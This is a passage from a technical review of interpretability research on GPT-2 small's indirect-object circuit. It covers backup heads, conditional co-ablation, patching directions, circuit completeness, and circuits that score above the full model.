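| 11.6 | Backup | −0.058 | Yes | – |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes | – |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes | +0.07 |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes | 0.02 at most, in either direction |
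| 11.10 | Negative | −0.035 | No | – |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | No | +0.10 |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | No | 0.02 at most, in either direction |

All seven heads that follow the law are counterweights. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* assigns these roles, although head 11.6 isn't among the eight backups that Wang and colleagues listed. The two studies agree on the three heads that respond most. Head 10.7's slope is seven times the next largest, which fits the evidence for copy suppression.

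Head 10.7 also went from harming the answer, with an effect of −1.25, to helping it slightly, at 0.27. Removing its opposition could only raise the effect to zero. Under the law, the remaining 0.27 would come from a positive own term, meaning that the head has some other source of information about the right name.

The case is much weaker for the backups. Only four of the eight listed backups follow the law, although *Every Ablation Is a Dose* concludes that the backup behaviour in this circuit is the release of a connection that was already active. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 barely respond. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 run in parallel with the core in the same layer, so ablating 9.6 and 9.9 can't change their output. If their effect on the answer grows, the cause must lie in later parts of the model.

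The four backups that most resemble name movers are 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10, and none of them has a large slope. This is surprising for 10.10, whose direct effect rose by about 0.8 in the TransformerLens tutorial when head 9.9 was set to zero. The tutorial was small and measured direct effects, whereas both newer studies include how later heads react, such as 11.10 suppressing the name that 10.10 promoted. These differences may explain the conflict, but neither study tests this. *Conditional Co-Ablation* treats the eight backups as dormant, ranking them near the bottom in the intact model and near the top once the name movers are removed.

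Vaidyanathan and colleagues provide separate evidence that the compensation is gradual. Adding head 9.9's normal output to a run on a three-name sentence raised the logit difference by 2.58, but taking it out of a normal run lowered the logit difference by only 0.29. The gap of about 2.28 comes from the rest of the model changing the head's effect. When they moved the output of 9.9 and five other heads step by step towards its three-name value, the gap grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

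Of the three heads that don't fit, 10.1 and 10.6 have flat responses, while 11.10 has a curved one. Much of the core's influence on 11.10 seems to pass through 10.7, which changes at the same time. When the researchers controlled 10.7 along with the core, 11.10's response became almost straight and its slope nearly quadrupled. This is a plausible explanation for the curve, but they found it by adjusting the experiment after 11.10 had failed the test.

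The count of seven also depends somewhat on how the slopes are measured and fitted. Under the measurement convention the researchers used for the true-or-false task, all ten heads have reliable slopes, but the predictions at new doses are less accurate. When the normal dose is left out of the fit, two of the reachable heads no longer have reliable slopes, and a head that the core can't influence gains one.

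### Two estimates for normalization

The paper's estimate for LayerNorm-style rescaling, at most 4.5 percent, and Rushing and Nanda's figure of around 30 percent measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't mean they conflict.

The 4.5 percent is the largest share of the change in a neuron's contribution that rescaling explained. It comes from a neuron in Qwen that contributed −2.86 on true statements. At a dose of −7, far outside the natural range, the final normalization multiplied every direct contribution by 0.89. That alone would have raised the neuron's contribution by about 0.315, which is 4.5 percent of the actual rise of 6.94. Within the natural range, rescaling explained at most 0.6 percent of the change. The researchers checked only three neurons, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

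The 30 percent figure is a share of an ablated head's direct effect, capped and averaged over many heads, and it counts the rescaling of the whole logit. In the earlier example, amplifying a logit of about 10 by 2 percent made up for 38 percent of a head's direct effect. The same amplification would add only 0.01 to the contribution of a single neuron that contributes 0.5. Rescaling can therefore look important when measured across the whole logit but negligible when measured for one neuron.

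The interventions also differ. The ablations that Rushing and Nanda used tended to shorten the running sum. Giving a core neuron the opposite signal replaces its original signal with another, so the sum may not shrink, and in Gemma and Qwen it grew on true statements. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* acknowledges that its low figure doesn't apply to ordinary ablations, for which it still recommends holding the normalization scale fixed.

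## Finding the backup heads that a circuit leaves out

Wang and colleagues noticed the backup name movers only after they had removed the ordinary ones. Most circuit searches instead score each head with the rest of the model intact. A backup may have no measurable effect there, so the search leaves it out. Researchers have tried to find these heads by patching in the opposite direction and by scoring every head again after removing the main ones.

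### Why an intact model hides a backup

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of a name mover and its backup as the two inputs of an OR gate, since either is enough to produce the answer. An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. When both inputs are 1, switching off either of them changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer in which two heads, x and y, feed the gate 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Their search found only one of the two heads, and a greedy search can't find both. Discarding x has no effect while y remains, so the search discards x. It then has to keep y because y is the only input left.

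The comparison with backup heads isn't exact, because x and y are both always active. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) distinguishes overdetermination, where several causes are each sufficient for the effect, from preemption, where one cause acts and keeps another from acting. Mueller counts backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. The backup head B in the three-head model fits this description, since it writes nothing while P is present.

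*Conditional Co-Ablation*, a July 2026 paper by Gong, Lu and colleagues, uses a small formula to show how completely an intact model can hide such a head:

answer = q + (1 − q)a

Here q is 1 while the main heads are present and 0 once they are gone, and a is the backup's activation, which is 1 unless the backup is ablated. While q is 1, the formula multiplies a by zero, so ablating the backup changes nothing and the gradient with respect to a is zero. A head with the same activation but no connection to the answer gives the same results. Once q is 0, the answer equals a, so ablating the backup destroys the answer, while ablating the unconnected head still does nothing.

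This proves the paper's first proposition, that no score based only on such measurements of the intact model can always distinguish a backup from an irrelevant component. The proof assumes a completely silent backup, but real ones aren't quite silent. On the prompts that Gong and colleagues used, the eight backup name movers together wrote 0.57 towards the right name in the intact model, so measurements of the intact model contain a little information that could help identify them.

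### Which direction of patching finds which gate

Researchers can patch in two directions. In noising, they run the model on the normal prompt and copy in outputs from a corrupted one, to see what breaks the behaviour. In denoising, they run it on the corrupted prompt and copy in outputs from the normal one, to see what restores the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use AND and OR gates to show that the two directions aren't symmetric. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, adds a third gate, the ADDER, whose output is the sum of its inputs.

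| Gate with two inputs | Output with none, one or both inputs | Noising one input | Denoising one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0, 0, 1 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| OR | 0, 1, 1 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| ADDER | 0, 1, 2 | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

Noising therefore finds the inputs of AND and ADDER gates, and denoising finds those of OR and ADDER gates. Chen and colleagues run a circuit search in both directions and compare the results to classify each edge. An edge that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER gate.

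The gates also explain why a faithful circuit can be incomplete. The smallest faithful circuit needs every input of each AND and ADDER gate but only one input of each OR gate, because one is enough to keep the gate on. Chen and colleagues test completeness by removing the circuit and checking that the rest of the model fails. To pass, the circuit must contain every input of each OR gate, because any input left out would keep the gate on, but it needs only one input of each AND gate. A circuit can therefore pass this test without being able to do the task. The original definition of completeness rules this out because it includes the faithfulness test.

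Most published methods use noising, so they tend to find circuits that are faithful but leave out some inputs to OR gates. Greedy searches and methods that train a mask over the edges usually keep one input per OR gate, and which one they keep depends on the search order or the starting values. Methods that use gradients to estimate each edge's effect, with every other edge intact, miss all of an OR gate's inputs.

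On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the edges mostly behave as labeled. In one comparison, a pair of OR edges had an effect of 0.28 on the output, measured by KL divergence, and either edge alone had an effect of 0.27. A pair of AND edges had an effect of 0.50 together and at most 0.04 alone, and a pair of ADDER edges had 0.65 together and about half that alone. This agreement is partly circular, because the edges were labeled by how they responded to patching. The gates' positions are better evidence for the labels. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, while AND gates joined heads with different functions, such as the duplicate token head and previous token head that an induction head needed.

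Chen and colleagues combine the two directions by adding up each edge's effects, which at most doubles the computation a search needs. With the greedy method of Conmy and colleagues and a limit of 1,000 edges, GPT-2 small was still right 40 percent of the time without the circuit found by noising, and 33 percent without the combined circuit, so the combined circuit had left out less of what the model uses. Denoising alone gave 34 percent, so nearly all of the gain came from switching to denoising. However, the denoising circuits were much less faithful than the noising ones, while the combined circuits were about as faithful. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds, as we would expect if noising had been picking one OR input more or less arbitrarily.

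Denoising can still miss a preempted backup. Suppose a researcher runs the three-head model on a corrupted prompt, where no head has information about the right answer, and restores one head's normal output. Restoring P brings back the full score of 2, but restoring B does nothing because B's normal output is 0. To see what B can do, the researcher has to remove P and let B's output change in response.

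### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues do this for every head in turn. The researcher first supplies a primary set S, the heads whose backups are of interest. For the indirect-object task, S is the three name movers, which leaves 141 candidates. The method then has five steps:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Ablate each candidate u by itself and record the change in the logits, δz(u).
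3. Ablate all of S together and record the new logits.
4. With S still ablated, ablate each candidate as well and record the further change, δz(u | S).
5. Rank the candidates by how much larger the second change is than the first.

The size of a change, E, is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over the prompts. Raising every logit equally counts as no change. The score is

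growth(u) = E(δz(u | S)) − E(δz(u))

It doesn't require gradients or knowing the right answer. Testing 141 candidates takes 283 runs over the prompts, in addition to the intact run. A scan of all the heads in Llama-3.1-8B took six minutes on one GPU.

In the three-head model, let S be P and let E be the squared change in the logit difference. Ablating B changes nothing while P is present but lowers the logit difference by 4/3 once P is gone, so B's growth is 16/9. Ablating N changes the logit difference by 1 with P present and by only 2/3 without it, so N's growth is −5/9. The growth score ranks B above N, whereas in the intact model N looked like the most important head and B the least.

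The second proposition says what the growth consists of. Two heads interact if ablating both has a different effect from the two separate effects added together, and the interaction is the difference:

I(u, s) = δz(u, s) − δz(u) − δz(s)

A three-way interaction is whatever the single effects and the pairwise interactions leave unexplained, and so on for larger groups. The proposition states that the change in a head's effect is the sum of its interactions with every non-empty subset R of the primary set:

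δz(u | S) − δz(u) = Σ I(R ∪ {u}), summed over all R ⊆ S with R ≠ ∅

With three name movers, the sum for each candidate has seven terms: three pairs, three triples and one group of four. Step 4 measures their total without computing each one separately. In the three-head model, the sum for B has only one term, 2 − 0 − 2/3 = 4/3, which is the effect B showed when P was gone.

The identity holds for any model, so it explains the score but isn't evidence that the score finds backups. It also describes a total, so interactions of opposite sign can cancel. The larger groups mattered little here, since a version that used only the pairs recovered the backups almost as well, though it took twice as many runs.

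### Recovering the eight backups

Gong and colleagues measured a logit difference of 2.57 in intact GPT-2 small on their prompts. The table shows how much it fell when they ablated heads separately and together.

| Heads ablated | Separate losses added up | Loss when ablated together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Each group compensates for the loss of the other, so removing both does 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate removals added together. About half of the logit difference still survives. The paper credits the eight backups with keeping the loss at 0.28 when only the name movers are removed, but its measurements of direct effects suggest that the backups account for only about half of the compensation. Their direct contribution rose by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68, while that of the other 133 heads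 rose by 1.16, from −0.77 to 0.39. Those 133 include the negative heads, which have less to counteract once the name movers are gone.

The researchers judged the ranking by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head that isn't on the list, where guessing gives 0.5. Growth scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best intact-model score, which uses gradients, and 0.603 for ordinary single ablation. Measuring only the effect after removing the name movers gave 0.758, because heads that were important all along also score highly. Using the before-and-after difference in the best gradient score raised its AUC to 0.938, so comparing the two states matters much more than how the effect is measured.

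Even with an AUC of 0.941, ranking heads by growth only partly identifies the backups. Only eight of the 141 candidates are backups, so a method can rank them well on average and still put other heads at the top. Four of the eight heads with the highest growth were backups, as were six of the top twenty.

Recovering the backup heads depends on removing the right primary heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in layer depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. With these as the primary set, the AUC was about 0.40, so disturbing the model by a similar amount isn't enough to expose the backups. A partial set works well (a single name mover gives 0.94), but adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowers the AUC to 0.74. The method can't find the primary set itself, so an analyst studying a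 new task must first identify the main heads with tools that self-repair can mislead.

The reference labels are another weak point. They come from a single circuit that Wang and colleagues assembled by hand. That team chose the backups by removing the name movers, which is also this method's first step. To check for circularity, Gong and colleagues made a second list without removing anything. It contains five heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little in the intact model. Growth recovered these heads with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation. Three of the five were already on the original list, and the new ones were heads 11.1 and 11.6.

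### Completing the circuit

Finding backup heads is useful only if adding them makes the circuit a better account of the model. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from both the circuit and the full model, and measured incompleteness as the gap between the resulting falls in logit difference. This single test is much narrower than a search over many sets of heads. The circuit without backups had an incompleteness of 0.47, and adding the eight heads with the highest growth cut it by about half, to 0.24.

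They also ran a freezing test, which checks whether a group of heads does any of the repair. They ablated the name movers but held the chosen heads at their outputs from the intact model, so they couldn't respond. The further loss in logit difference measures how much those heads' response had made up for the ablation. The table compares several ways of choosing eight heads. Co-activation picks heads whose outputs are large on the same prompts as the name movers' outputs.

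| Eight heads chosen by | Listed backups among them | Incompleteness after adding them | Loss when frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in effect | 4 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| Effect after removal only | 1 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Best intact-model score | 0 | 0.31 | 1.36 |
| Co-activation | 3 | 0.40 | 1.97 |
| Chance | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| The original list | 8 | 0.30 | 0.57 |

The heads chosen by growth clearly take part in the repair, but neither test can identify a backup. The selection with the lowest incompleteness has only one listed backup, and its response to losing the name movers has almost no effect. Freezing causes the two largest losses in selections that rank below growth on the AUC. Freezing a negative head also causes a loss, because the head then keeps opposing the answer at full strength. In the three-head model without P, freezing N at −1 lowers the score from 4/3 to 1, even though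 N never supports the answer.

The paper also tests selections of eight heads against the original list of backups. It removes the name movers together with the eight selected heads, and measures how close the result is to removing the name movers together with the listed backups. On average, the logit difference was 0.99 away from this reference for the growth selection and 1.24 away for a random selection. The paper calls the growth selection a close match, which is generous given that the intact model's logit difference is only 2.57. The full output distributions did agree better, with a KL divergence of 0.17 for the growth selection and 0.47 for the random one.

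No one has labelled backup heads in other models, so Gong and colleagues tested eight of these models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, on a different task, in which the models had to continue repeated sequences of random tokens. They took each model's four strongest induction heads as the primary set, removed them together with ten more heads, and measured the total loss in performance. In every model, the loss was larger when they chose the ten heads by growth than when they chose them at random. The ratio ranged from 1.9 in Pythia-160M to 22 in Qwen2.5-7B.

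This shows that the method finds heads that matter in other models, but not that those heads are backups. Scores from the intact model did about as well. Averaged over model families, choosing the ten heads by the best gradient score gave a total loss 6.9 times the random baseline, and choosing them by growth gave 6.7 times. Single ablation beat growth in three of the eight models. Some of the induction heads were probably active all along, which would leave little for a second scan to find.

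### Dormant backups and standing counterweights

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until the name movers fail. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* describes what looks like the same behaviour differently, as the release of counterweights that were already at work. Both descriptions can fit the same head, because a counterweight doesn't have to oppose the answer in the intact model and may, like a dormant backup, contribute almost nothing to it.

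The table gives the contributions of three invented heads to the logit difference. All three rise by 1 when the name movers' signal disappears.

| Invented head | Full signal | Half signal | No signal | Growth in squared effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes the answer in proportion to the signal | −1 | −½ | 0 | −1 |
| Takes over gradually | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Switches on late | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

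The head that takes over gradually is both a dormant backup and a standing counterweight. The head that only opposes the answer is a counterweight but not a backup, and the late switch is a backup that doesn't follow the dose law. Growth doesn't distinguish a gradual takeover from a switch. The slope of the dose law doesn't show whether a gradual head opposes the answer, because it is −1 for both gradual heads.

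As a group, the real backups look most like the gradual takeover. Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' outputs in four equal steps and measured the average loss from ablating a backup at each step. It rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The increases are almost equal, with no sign of a threshold, and the backups were helping slightly from the start. But these figures are averages over eight heads and many prompts, so they could rise smoothly even if individual heads switched on at different points.

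The two papers disagree about some heads. Gong and colleagues use 10.6 as their example of a dormant backup because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers were removed. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, the slope for 10.6 is too small to distinguish from zero. The different interventions could explain this. Gong and colleagues set all three name movers to zero, which also removes any constant output that those heads write on every prompt. Ahmad and colleagues moved only 9.6 and 9.9 towards their values on a prompt with the names swapped, which keeps the constant output and leaves 10.0 working. A head that responds to losing the constant output would look like a backup in the first experiment and inert in the second. The papers agree better on 11.6, which is on the second list of dormant heads and also has a clearly negative slope.

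OR-gate behaviour doesn't reliably show which heads back up the name movers either. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that five of the eight backups (9.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10) have a larger effect when restored to a corrupted run than when removed from a normal one, as inputs to an OR gate should. Yet 10.1 and 10.10 hardly responded when the name movers were removed, while 11.2, which lacks this pattern, responded more than any other backup they reported. A head's OR-like behaviour can come from its interactions with any part of the model, not just the name movers.

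Researchers could distinguish these descriptions by using name-swapped prompts and weakening all three name movers together in small steps, with most steps close to full strength. At each step they would measure each backup's contribution while holding the other late heads and the normalization scale fixed, and look at individual prompts as well as averages. A negative contribution when the name movers are at full strength would indicate standing opposition. A contribution that starts near zero and rises as soon as the name movers are weakened would indicate a gradual takeover, and one that stays flat before rising would indicate a switch. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out such a switch.

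Heads 9.0 and 9.7 may be neither. None of the name movers comes before these two heads, so removing the name movers can't change the two heads' outputs. Holding the later parts of the model fixed should therefore remove any apparent backup behaviour in them.

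## The indirect-object circuit scoring above the full model

A circuit without its backup heads breaks too easily when researchers remove more of it. The published indirect-object circuit can also err by scoring too high. In two retests, it favoured the correct name more strongly than the full GPT-2 small model does.

### Testing connections instead of heads

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as heads joined by particular connections, but the node-level test on which it scored 87 percent also kept connections that the circuit lacks, such as those from the previous token heads directly to the name movers. Miller and colleagues repeated the test at the edge level, scoring the circuit by the ratio of its logit difference to the full model's.

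When they kept each connection only at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100 percent, and they put the average close to 150 percent. They call this concerning because this version of the test best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed.

Causal scrubbing, a stricter test, lowered the score, which Variengien attributed partly to resampling and partly to testing paths rather than nodes. The result from Miller and colleagues suggests that restricting the connections can also raise the score, depending on which ones are removed.

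Some of the overshoot may come from how the circuit was converted into a list of edges. Conmy and colleagues made the list from the original diagram by joining every pair of heads that the diagram connects and adding the links to and from the MLP layers. The token positions are based on the programmer's reading of the paper, according to *Ioi official*, a documentation page for AutoCircuit, the code library that Miller and colleagues released. Wang and colleagues might have drawn some of these connections differently.

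### Replacement values, token positions and name order

Miller and colleagues found that mean ablation gave higher scores than resampling, although the difference was statistically significant only in the node-level test. The score also rose steadily as they averaged over more prompts. Resampling amounts to an average over one prompt, so the two findings may have the same cause. They suspect that an average over few prompts still pushes the model towards particular wrong names. This can't fully explain the results, because the logit difference compares only "Mary" with "John", and a push towards a third name should affect both about equally.

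*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) used normalized faithfulness to compare replacement values for the published circuit and three circuits from automated searches. It added a third kind of replacement, optimal ablation, which fits a constant for each ablated component so that the circuit's predictions match the model's as closely as possible.

| Circuit | Mean ablation | Resample ablation | Optimal ablation |
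|---|---|---|---|
| Published circuit (26 heads) | 95.6% | 64.4% | 90.6% |
| Greedy search of Conmy and colleagues (402 edges) | 116.7% | 88.7% | 86.9% |
| EAP-IG, which ranks edges using gradients (6,498 edges) | 98.7% | 90.5% | 98.5% |
| Edge Pruning, which trains a mask over edges (256 to 268 edges) | 148.6% | 100.2% | 97.1% |

All four circuits scored highest with mean ablation. The Edge Pruning circuits look almost perfect under resampling, which the researchers also used to select them, but the same edges overshoot the full model by nearly half under mean ablation. A likely reason is that the omitted helpful and harmful contributions roughly cancel under resampling but not under mean ablation.

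The published circuit's score of 95.6 percent is also higher than the original 87 percent, although both tests are node-level and use mean ablation. Zhang and colleagues averaged over 128 prompts per template, compared with about seven in the original test, which probably accounts for some of the difference. They also subtracted the empty circuit's score, so the two percentages aren't on quite the same scale.

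The scores also depend on token positions, and fell consistently when Miller and colleagues stopped distinguishing between them. In AutoCircuit, ignoring positions means that a connection in the circuit stays active everywhere in the sentence. The lower scores therefore came from tests with more of the model running, as we would expect if some of the restored activity works against the right name.

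In the node-level test, the circuit also scored higher when the correct name came second ("John and Mary went to the store, John gave") than when it came first ("Mary and John went to the store, John gave"). Each order made up half the prompts.

GPT-2 small seems to handle the two name orders differently. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt, and the circuits split cleanly into two groups by order. Name mover 9.9 appeared in both groups but received different signals. When the right name came second, four earlier heads marked it with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". When it came first, the signals were more general cues about parallel structure. A single fixed circuit could easily capture one mechanism better than the other, but Franco and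 colleagues didn't measure faithfulness for each order, so the link to the scores is a guess.

### Why removing connections might raise the score

Miller and colleagues don't identify a cause for the overshoot, but the three-head model shows how it could arise without any head missing. A circuit could contain all three heads and their connections to the output but lack some of the connections between heads. If B receives no signal from P, it writes 2, as it would if P were ablated. If N doesn't receive a head's output, it doesn't oppose that output.

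| Connections removed | P writes | B writes | N writes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | −1 | 100% |
| P to N | 3 | 0 | 0 | 150% |
| P to B | 3 | 2 | −5/3 | 167% |
| P to N and P to B | 3 | 2 | −2/3 | 217% |
| All three (P to N, P to B, B to N) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 250% |

A node-level test would give this circuit 100 percent, because it keeps all of the heads and so all of their connections.

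The edge list that Miller and colleagues tested has similar gaps, which suggest three possible explanations. These are inferences from the list, and no experiment here has tested them on the edge-level circuit.

The first possible explanation is that the negative heads provide weaker opposition in the circuit than in the full model. The edge list has no direct connection from the name movers into the negative heads, and McDougall and colleagues found that the negative heads depend on the name movers' signal. An indirect route through the MLP layers seems to remain, so the opposition probably weakens rather than disappears. The list keeps the negative heads' connections to the output, so a missing path out of them is unlikely to be the problem.

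Even losing the negative heads' effect entirely might not account for a score of 150 percent. In the minimality tests of Wang and colleagues, removing both negative heads raised the circuit's logit difference by 1.45, or 41 percent of the full model's 3.56. Adding that to the original 87 percent gives only 128 percent. The comparison is rough, partly because Miller and colleagues found that averaging each prompt's percentage gives a higher figure than comparing the average logit differences.

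The second possible explanation is that the backup heads copy the right name while the name movers are still copying it. The list has no direct connection from the name movers to the backup heads either, so the backups might act as if the name movers had been removed. When Gong and colleagues did remove the name movers, the backups' direct contribution rose by 1.11, in a model with a logit difference of 2.57. Even half that rise would add about 20 percentage points to the score.

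The third explanation is missing interference, meaning that the helpful heads no longer receive information that normally worsens their output. In the edge list, the name movers can read the prompt's actual names only at the position of "Mary", and they read replacement values at both positions of "John". In the full model, the name movers attend partly to "John" and copy it a little, which lowers the logit difference. The edge-level circuit can't copy "John" in this way. Its scores are lower without token positions, which fits this explanation because the name movers can then read "John" again. But that change also restores many other signals, including some that let the negative heads suppress "John", so it doesn't test this explanation in isolation.

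Researchers could tell the three apart by adding the missing connections back one group at a time and seeing which groups lower the score. All three might contribute.

### Prompts that repeat the right name

The second retest used prompts that repeat the right name as well as the wrong one, as in "Mary and John went to the store. Mary had a good day. John gave a drink to". The circuit's rule is to discard the repeated name, which leaves no name to output on these prompts.

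*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani et al., 2024) tested GPT-2 small and the published indirect-object circuit on prompts that mention the right name two or three times before the answer. Both still favoured the right name on average. The circuit favoured it more strongly, with a logit difference 1.285 times the full model's for two mentions and 2.586 times for three.

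These scores divide the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, so they also rise when the full model does worse. On the similar prompts that Wang and colleagues tried, the full model's logit difference fell to 1.23. A circuit that ignored the extra mention and stayed at its usual 3.10 would have scored 252 percent there without improving.

Nainani and colleagues call the mechanism behind the circuit's success S2 hacking. S2 is the usual label for the second mention of the wrong name, here the second "John". It works in three steps:

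1. The circuit keeps its duplicate token and induction heads only at S2. In the full model, these heads can also signal at the second "Mary" that her name has occurred before. The ablation replaces their output at that position with an average, so this signal disappears.
2. The S-inhibition heads, at the end of the sentence, look for names marked as repeated. In the full model, the second "Mary" competes with the second "John" for their attention. In the circuit, only "John" carries the mark, so they attend mainly to him.
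3. The S-inhibition heads then steer the name movers away from "John" but not from "Mary". The name movers attend more to "Mary" and copy her name, and the logit difference rises.

The ablation therefore turns a prompt with two repeated names back into one with a single repeated name, which the original rule can solve. The circuit gives the right answer here because of how the researchers isolated it. S2 hacking can't explain why the full model still favours the right name, because the full model receives the signal from the second "Mary".

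To check this, the researchers restored the paths through the second "Mary", and the ratio fell from 1.285 to 0.77. The drop is about half of the full model's logit difference. Since the full model uses these paths, this is good evidence that leaving them out had caused the overshoot. The new ratio is below 1, so the circuit may still lack something that supports the right name. A search that maximized the ratio would have rejected these paths.

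Nainani and colleagues also searched for new circuits on the altered prompts. Both new circuits used every head in the original one. The circuit for two mentions had 120 edges, 110 of them (92 percent) from the original, and the circuit for three mentions had 130, also with 110 (85 percent) from the original. The new edges were additional inputs to the same heads. They take this as a sign that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. The choice of heads does generalize, but the original circuit gave up to 2.6 times the model's logit difference despite sharing most of its edges with the new ones, so a high overlap doesn't mean that two circuits behave alike.

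### Right answers where the model is wrong

A circuit can outperform the model on some prompts even when its average score is below 100 percent. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one on 884 of 100,000 ordinary indirect-object prompts. Under mean ablation, the published circuit picked the same name as the model on 99.5 percent of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2 percent of those the model got wrong. Because there were only two names to choose from, the circuit was right on the other 85 percent of the model's errors.

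Resampling raised the share of reproduced errors to 40.6 percent, but agreement on the prompts that the model got right fell to 91.2 percent. The circuit may therefore reproduce some of the additional errors only because it performs worse overall.

To find out what was missing, the researchers added heads at particular token positions until the circuit reproduced more of the errors. With 63 additions, the final circuit reproduced 75 percent of the model's errors on 26,000 new prompts, up from 14 percent, while agreement on the other prompts fell only from 99.3 to 98.9 percent. Random additions of a similar kind reproduced at most 41 percent of the errors. Pushing the original circuit's output towards the wrong name by a constant amount reproduced 20 percent, with the same loss of correct answers, so most of the errors don't come from a bias that is equally strong on every prompt.

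The additions reproduced 137 errors that the original circuit had missed, and the researchers traced two routes behind them. One starts from the object being given. After "Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", information about the object changes what the S-inhibition heads write, and the name movers copy "Courtney" instead of "Sara". When the researchers made the added heads take information from the word "snack" instead of the original object, the circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated this while preventing the S-inhibition heads from changing, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Much of the object's influence seems to pass through the S-inhibition heads, although it isn't clear which aspect of the object matters.

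The other route starts with five heads in the first layer, which alter how the model represents the right name. The name movers then retrieve that name less and the negative heads retrieve it more, and both changes favour the wrong answer. Restoring only the signals that later heads use to find the right name reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

### Separating opposition from interference

Overshoot has two sources in these results. In omitted opposition, a component that pushes against the answer is missing or no longer receives the signal that makes it push. In omitted interference, the helpful heads work better than in the full model because the circuit has lost information that would have interfered with them. Either can produce the same score, but the sum of direct effects helps tell them apart.

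Let d_M(v) be component v's direct effect in the full model and d_C(v) its direct effect when only the circuit is active. With the final normalization scale held fixed, the gap between the circuit and the model is

m(C) − m(M) = Σ over omitted v [d_C(v) − d_M(v)] + Σ over kept v [d_C(v) − d_M(v)]

The first sum is the change in score due to the missing components. If an omitted head writes −1 in the full model and its replacement value favours neither name, it adds 1 to the gap. The second sum is the change due to the remaining components. In S2 hacking, the name movers should write more towards "Mary" than they do in the full model, so the gap should appear in the second sum.

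Both cases occur in the three-head model, with the same score. The circuit {P, B} scores 150 percent because N is missing, so the whole gap of 1 is in the first sum. The circuit with all three heads but no connection from P to N also scores 150 percent, but the whole gap is in the second sum. Breaking down this second circuit by head shows that N has stopped opposing the answer and that P and B haven't changed. In the edge-level test by Miller and colleagues, the same breakdown would show whether the negative heads had weakened, the backups had taken over or the name movers had improved.

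This breakdown shows where the gap appears but can't identify the missing input that caused it. To identify it, researchers have to restore the suspected input and measure the heads again, as Nainani and colleagues did with the paths through the second "Mary". One missing input can also cause both kinds of overshoot, as in the second route found by Zhang and colleagues.

Signed scores for individual edges are a way to look for opposition with less compute. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimated how ablating each edge would change the logit difference on this task. The estimates were mostly increases for edges from the negative heads and mostly decreases for edges from the name movers. They centred on zero for the duplicate token, induction and S-inhibition heads, which are the heads involved in S2 hacking. The sign of an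 edge's average score is therefore much less likely to reveal interference than opposition.

Combining an edge's effects across token positions can hide interference completely. On a prompt that repeats both names, a duplicate token head helps at the second "John" and hurts at the second "Mary", so its total effect could be close to zero. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, warn that such cancellation makes searches miss important edges, so they score each edge separately at every position.

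## Scores far outside 0 to 100 percent on garden-path sentences and exam questions

A garden-path sentence misleads the reader at first. Someone who has read "After the politician signed the bill" probably thinks that the politician signed the bill, and expects a comma next. If the next word is "was", the reader has to reinterpret the sentence, because "the bill" must be the subject of a new clause. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, looked for the circuits that determine which continuation a model prefers. One circuit had a faithfulness score of 3.48, meaning that its gain over the empty circuit averaged about three and a half times the full model's.

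A circuit can score far outside 0 to 100 percent either because it lacks components that oppose the answer or because the full model's own gain, the denominator of the score, is close to zero.

### Features for and against the garden path

These circuits consist of features rather than heads. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a component's output as a sum of a few vectors from a large fixed set. Each vector in the set is a feature, and many respond to something recognizable, such as the subject of a sentence.

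Hanna and Mueller estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the difference in probability between the two continuations. In Pythia-70m, they kept every feature with an estimated effect above 0.1 in either direction, so a feature could enter the circuit by supporting either reading. In Google's larger Gemma-2-2b, they raised the threshold to 0.12 to keep the circuits small enough to label by hand.

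| Model | Example sentence | Features in the circuit | Faithfulness |
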